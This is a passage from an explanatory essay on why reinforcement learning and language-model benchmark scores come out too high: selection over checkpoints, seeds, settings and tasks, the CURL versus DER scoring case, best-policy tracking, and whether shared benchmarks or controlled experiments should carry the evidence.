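A correct final answer can also overstate what a model understood. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) introduces a test of 75 problems in quantum field theory, on which the strongest models score above 95%. It finds that models sometimes give a correct answer that their written reasoning doesn't support. This doesn't prove that the answer was a guess, because the network may have carried out steps that it didn't write down, but it is a reason to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

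### New questions as task variations

Testing a language model on fresh questions is like testing a game-playing agent on a new level or with the coin moved. The test still requires the skill that the designers care about, but it removes something else that could have produced the score. What it removes depends on the kind of fresh question.

| Type of test | Counterpart in games | What it removes | What it can miss |
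|---|---|---|---|
| Questions newer than the training data, such as AIME 2025 | New levels | Memorised answers | A difference in difficulty between the old and new tests |
| Generated questions, such as RandomCalculation | Levels made by a program | Memorised answers, with as many questions as needed | Skills that a program can't easily test |
| Known questions with changed conditions | A moved coin | The match between a familiar question and its old answer | Reliance on a memorised method |
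| Unpublished questions from experts, such as TheoPhysEval | New levels designed by hand | Published answers | Small differences, because there are few questions |

As in games, a lower score on the new version can simply mean that the new version is harder. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared published results in theoretical physics with problems that change the theoretical conditions. Five models solved between 49% and 68% of the published problems and, without access to outside material, between 19% and 74% of the changed ones. At least one model therefore did better on the changed problems than any model did on the published ones, which we wouldn't expect if the changed problems were harder for all the models or if all the models relied on memory. The models' scores also differed much more on the changed problems.

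To find out what reinforcement learning added, a tester has to give the model both old and new questions before and after training. Suppose its score rises from 50% to 70% on an old test and from 30% to 31% on a new one. The new test may be harder, which could explain the low score, but the tiny gain suggests that what the model learned applies mainly to the old questions. If training with random rewards produces the same pattern, the information in the rewards probably wasn't the cause. If the new score instead rises to 50%, and only with correct rewards, memory is a poor explanation.

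New test problems don't stay unseen for long. The answer to one TheoPhysEval problem appeared in print soon after the experiments, and the researchers have put the whole set online, where later models may learn from it.

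## Why do benchmark claims come out too high, and what would make one credible?

Running many tests and reporting the best result can make a score too high, even when the test is new and the agent has found no shortcut.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes and has stopped improving. Its developers save 20 *checkpoints*, copies of the policy from different moments in training, and test each one on 10 episodes. If F(k) is the chance that a single test gives at most k successes, and the tests are independent, the best of the 20 results averages

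10 − Σ F(k)^20 = 10 − (0.886 + 0.387 + 0.026 + …) ≈ 8.7 successes

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 9. The developers can therefore expect to report about 87% for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. They have a 61% chance of seeing at least one checkpoint with 9 or 10 successes. With only five checkpoints the best result averages 77%, and with 20 checkpoints and 100 episodes for each it averages about 69%.

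The tests may not be independent. If every checkpoint plays from the same ten starting states in nearly the same way, the scores rise and fall together and the best score is closer to 60%. In this example, ten fresh episodes with the winner would average 60%. Real checkpoints differ in skill, so the winner may be better than the others, but its score still includes some luck.

### Seeds, settings and tasks

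Picking the best seed works differently, because the chosen policy may really be better. Suppose an algorithm's training runs produce policies whose true success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of five runs then averages about 72%. Testing that policy on fresh episodes would confirm its higher success rate, but only new training runs would show that the algorithm averages 60%. Patterson and colleagues write that "the seed is NOT a tuneable hyperparameter" (a hyperparameter is a setting such as the learning rate).

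Choosing the best of several settings is normal, but it also inflates scores. Suppose eight settings work equally well, each gets three training runs, and the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. The highest of the eight averages will typically be about 4 points too high. As Patterson and colleagues point out, researchers can raise the reported score of an unchanged algorithm by trying more settings.

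Selecting tasks can have an effect of the same size. If two equally good algorithms differ by chance on 20 tasks, again with a standard deviation of 5 points, either one will lead by almost 4 points on average on the ten tasks that favour it most. A team can also try several training lengths and report the one that suits its method, because Korkmaz found that how algorithms rank with little training data doesn't reliably predict how they rank with a lot.

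### How a scoring rule put the wrong algorithm ahead

Reporting the best of several results reversed a ranking on the 26 games of Atari 100k, where the papers on two newer algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, compared them with an older one, DER. The usual score is the agent's performance at the end of training, but the CURL paper evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest score. The SUNRISE paper tried eight settings with three runs each and reported the results of the best setting for each game.

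Agarwal and colleagues applied both rules to DER. Under CURL's rule, DER scored far above CURL's published figures. When they scored both algorithms at the end of training, across 100 runs, they found strong evidence that DER was better, although the published comparison had put CURL ahead.

The researchers imitated SUNRISE's rule by giving DER a setting that changed nothing and picking the best of eight identical versions on each game. This selection accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead over DER. The published lead was therefore a poor measure of SUNRISE's advantage, though SUNRISE may still be better.

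CURL's published score came from 20 runs, more than most papers on this benchmark used. But taking the maximum raised the score of every run, so averaging over more runs or over the 26 games couldn't correct the error. An interquartile mean or a confidence interval calculated from these scores would also be too high.

### Is the last policy a safer choice?

Reporting the last policy avoids this bias, but agents sometimes get worse late in training, so the last policy may not be the best one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO in seven simulated control environments, with tasks such as landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs, using 30 seeds in each. To get a reference score, they ran every policy produced during training from the same 500 starting states.

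Software libraries use three rules to decide which policy to return. The simplest returns the last one. The second returns the policy with the best recent training results, here averaged over 50 episodes. The third periodically pauses training to run the current policy on separate validation episodes, and returns the policy that does best on them. The researchers used five validation episodes at a time and limited the amount of validation to about a fifth of the amount of training.

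They measured how close each choice came to the best policy visited:

accuracy = (chosen policy's return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

If the returns of a run's policies ranged from 0 to 1,000, choosing a policy with a return of 760 would give an accuracy of 76%. The test was stricter for the validation rule, because the "best return" also counted policies that the run would have reached if it had spent the validation time on training.

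The researchers also measured *efficiency*, the share of training time a run took to first reach a policy as good as the chosen one. They divided each run into an early, a middle and a late phase, which gives 21 combinations of environment and phase. The table counts the combinations by their median over the 30 seeds.

| Policy returned | Accuracy of 75% or more | Accuracy below 25% | Efficiency of 75% or more |
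|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Best in training | 20 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Best in validation | 21 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

All three rules usually came fairly close to the best policy. They fell short mainly in the early phase, particularly in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The last policy had low efficiency, meaning that most runs had produced an equally good one much earlier, partly because some kept training long after they had stopped improving.

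Validation helped most when performance had dropped. When the current policy had lost at least three-quarters of the distance between the run's best return and its average so far, the validation rule beat the last policy every time and the training rule 92% of the time, excluding ties. When it had lost less than a quarter of that distance, the figures were 66% and 75%.

According to the paper's abstract, common rules can miss the best policy by a considerable margin. Judging by these medians, this is mainly a problem when training is unstable, though a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst seeds are. The study tested only PPO, and the loss could be larger for an algorithm whose performance varies more.

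These shortfalls understate what training achieved, whereas CURL's rule overstated it. A team can avoid both errors by using one set of episodes to choose the policy and another to score it. Five validation episodes were enough for choosing, because they ranked the policies in much the same order as the 500 reference episodes did, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 depending on the environment. But the chosen policy's average over those five episodes shouldn't be the published score, because it is the highest of many noisy results, like the 87% in the first example. Echevarrieta and colleagues scored the chosen policies from the 500 other starting states.

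### When picking the best is the right thing to do

A team that will use only one policy can pick the best of many, provided it tests the winner on fresh episodes. With 100 episodes, a measured success rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points on either side. With 400, the margin is about 5 points. The test episodes should also vary in the same ways that conditions will vary in use.

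The team can use the fresh episodes for only one final evaluation. If the result is disappointing and the team tries the second-best checkpoint instead, those episodes have become part of the selection, and the team needs a new set to evaluate its final choice.

Some researchers have used the same reasoning to defend reporting an algorithm's best run, since a user could also train several agents and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues call this argument "seemingly reasonable but faulty". Training N agents with algorithm A and keeping the best is a different algorithm, which they write as A^N, and each batch of N agents counts as only one run of it. Ten runs of A^20 would therefore require training 200 agents. A fair comparison would also keep the best of 20 agents for the competing algorithm.

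### Unequal tuning

The inventors of a new algorithm usually spend months on it, but they may spend only an afternoon on the *baseline*, the older method it has to beat. Patterson and colleagues call this the designer's curse. They illustrate it with a simple agent, "DeepQ", on a lunar-landing task. DeepQ looked much better than a freely available version of DQN whose settings had been tuned for a different environment. When DQN was retuned for the landing task, it did much better, and DeepQ no longer looked like a breakthrough.

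At a minimum, every algorithm should get the same number of hyperparameter combinations to try. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter with six values, a rival with two hyperparameters could get three values of one and two of the other, which also makes six combinations. Equal counts don't make the comparison fully fair, because inventors know which values are worth trying for their own method. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest testing on tasks where the baseline's inventors have already tuned it. Another option is to handicap the new method, for example with a smaller network. If it still wins, unequal tuning effort is a less likely explanation.

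The seeds used for tuning need the same care as the validation episodes. If a team tries many settings on seeds 1 to 5 and then reports the best setting's average on those same seeds, the average includes the luck that helped that setting win. The simplest remedy is to choose the setting with one group of seeds, then retrain with new seeds and report only the new results.

The first-stage runs don't count towards the final score, however, and luck in those runs may lead the team to choose a setting that isn't the best. The method can then look slightly worse than it could be, and the second-stage interval doesn't include the uncertainty about that choice. Patterson and colleagues propose resampling the runs of every setting many times and picking the winner in each resample, which shows how much the choice depends on chance. They present this as a way to overcome the upward bias, which seems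 too optimistic because each resample again reports the highest average among the same runs that determined the winner. The final score still needs new seeds.

Even when the tuning is fair, a score can overstate how well an agent will perform in practice. An engineer who wants an agent to control the cooling of a data centre can't try dozens of settings on the real building, so the relevant score comes from settings fixed in advance. Researchers have imitated this situation on Atari by tuning on five games and keeping the same settings for the others.

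### Should benchmarks do less of the work?

Even with fair tuning and new seeds, ranking several similar algorithms takes far more runs than most teams can manage. *Position*, which estimated that a rigorous benchmark needs 1,000 seeds or more, concludes that benchmarks shouldn't be the only evidence for an algorithm. It also objects that a benchmark can show that an algorithm did well but not why, a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. In its survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% included benchmark experiments and 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works.

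The paper recommends relying more on such controlled experiments and gives an example about exploration. An agent moves around a small grid of four rooms with two goals, one worth 5 points that is ten steps from the start and one worth 10 points that is 17 steps away. One exploration method gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, while another starts episodes in places it has rarely visited. The researchers asked whether these methods improve the policy everywhere or only in the places the agent often visits. The grid is small enough to calculate the best achievable return from every square, so they could measure how far each agent fell short across the whole grid.

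Across 100 runs per method, changing the starting places improved the policy over more of the grid, and did about as well as starting from random squares. None of the methods came close to the best achievable returns everywhere, which raised a new question about the learning rate. A team with enough compute for only one long run can still do this kind of experiment. It can save the agent partway through, switch the exploration method, train briefly, measure the change, and go back to the saved copy to try another method.

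A finding from a four-room grid may not hold for a large neural network. *Position* accepts this and keeps benchmarks as a check that an idea works outside the controlled experiment. That check needs fewer runs because it supports a weaker claim than "best algorithm". Patterson and colleagues are more hopeful about transfer, arguing that explanations apply to new problems better than rankings do. They cite the "deadly triad", three conditions that often make a family of learning algorithms fail when they occur together. An engineer can check whether a new problem has all three, but an Atari ranking doesn't provide comparable conditions to check.

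Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, agrees that the statistics are poor but thinks it matters more that nobody has specified what problem benchmark improvements should carry over to. Hardly anyone cares about Atari scores for their own sake, so researchers who report them are implicitly claiming that the improvement will carry over to some other problem, which Vinitsky calls the "hidden challenge problem". This was less of an issue in image recognition, because its main benchmark, ImageNet, was interesting in itself and resembled many other useful tasks.

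Readers of a reinforcement learning paper therefore take the idea and ignore the numbers. According to Vinitsky, this is why so many people still use variants of PPO after about ten years, since it has already worked in games, robotics and language models, which is better evidence of transfer than a table of benchmark scores. But this evidence also has a selection problem, because people seldom hear about the projects where PPO didn't work. Vinitsky raises a similar doubt about other techniques that became standard after one famous success and might make results worse elsewhere.

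Even a thousand seeds would not show that a benchmark score carries over to a real problem. *Towards Deployable RL* (2023) argued that the best methods for Atari and for simulated robots had become very different from each other, which suggests that researchers were fitting their methods to the benchmarks. Results can differ even between two versions of one task, as Voelcker and colleagues found with Hopper. For language models, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that methods with strong benchmark scores still struggle when the type or difficulty of the questions changes.

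Vinitsky proposes testing on a very large number of benchmarks and agreeing on a rule for turning the results into a ranking, which is nearly the opposite of what *Position* recommends. Faster simulators, such as those in the PufferLib software, would make this feasible. *Position* itself offers some support for the idea, since it found that adding environments reduced the uncertainty about which algorithm was best. But Vinitsky concedes that the fast environments are still stand-ins for the problems people care about. They also favour algorithms that need a lot of play over algorithms that use more computation to learn from each step.

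### The case for keeping shared benchmarks

The CURL case is a good argument for shared benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues could find the error because CURL, SUNRISE and DER had all played the same 26 games. If each paper had used its own controlled experiment, there would have been no common score to recalculate. Agarwal and colleagues also published every individual run, so others can check their conclusions or apply a different statistic without training any agents.

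*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) collects tracked experiments from many algorithms so that researchers without much computing power can compare a new method with existing data. The comparison is valid only if the scoring rule, training length and environment version match. Researchers who reuse a published baseline also inherit any poor tuning it had.

A benchmark can also be used for a controlled experiment. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) defends games as "microcosms", isolated and measurable environments that contain some of the difficulties of the real world. Cornelisse trained a PPO agent that reached 71% of the maximum return in Craftax, a game of crafting and fighting, then went beyond demonstrating the score by asking what had made the improvement possible and what makes the game hard.

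The objection that benchmarks need too many runs is strongest for rankings of algorithms that perform almost equally well, and few people need those. A benchmark can reveal a large improvement or a frequent failure with far fewer runs, provided everyone uses the same scoring rule. Vinitsky's objection is harder to answer, because no statistic can show that a gain on Atari will carry over to cooling a data centre. An engineer with that problem needs a test that resembles it. Someone who only wants to know why an algorithm fails will often learn more from a grid with four rooms.

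### Matching the claim to the evidence

The easiest way to improve any benchmark claim is to state how many checkpoints, seeds, settings and tasks the result was chosen from. For example, "the best of 20 checkpoints, tested on 10 episodes each" takes one line and lets a reader estimate how much of the score may be luck. The evidence also has to fit the claim. The quotations in the last column are invented examples.

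| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording that weaker evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| This policy scores well | Fresh episodes, run after the team has chosen the policy, under the conditions of use. A report of the failures as well as the average. A comparison with a simple policy, such as random play. | "The best of 20 checkpoints succeeded in 9 of its 10 test episodes. We have not tested it again." |
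| This algorithm is better | Enough training runs of each algorithm to detect the claimed gap, on seeds not used for tuning. Equal tuning and the same scoring rule for all. Tasks chosen before the results were known, and an interval for the difference. | "In three runs each, X averaged 2 points more than Y on these six tasks. This is too few runs to tell which is better." |
| This agent has learned the concept | Changed versions of the task that separate the concept from likely shortcuts, with predictions written down in advance and a check that the changes don't make the task harder. For a claim about what drives the agent's actions, an intervention inside the network. For a claim about the algorithm, the same tests on several training runs. | "The agent averages 19 points in ordinary Pong. We have not tested it with the opponent frozen, so it may depend on the opponent's paddle." |
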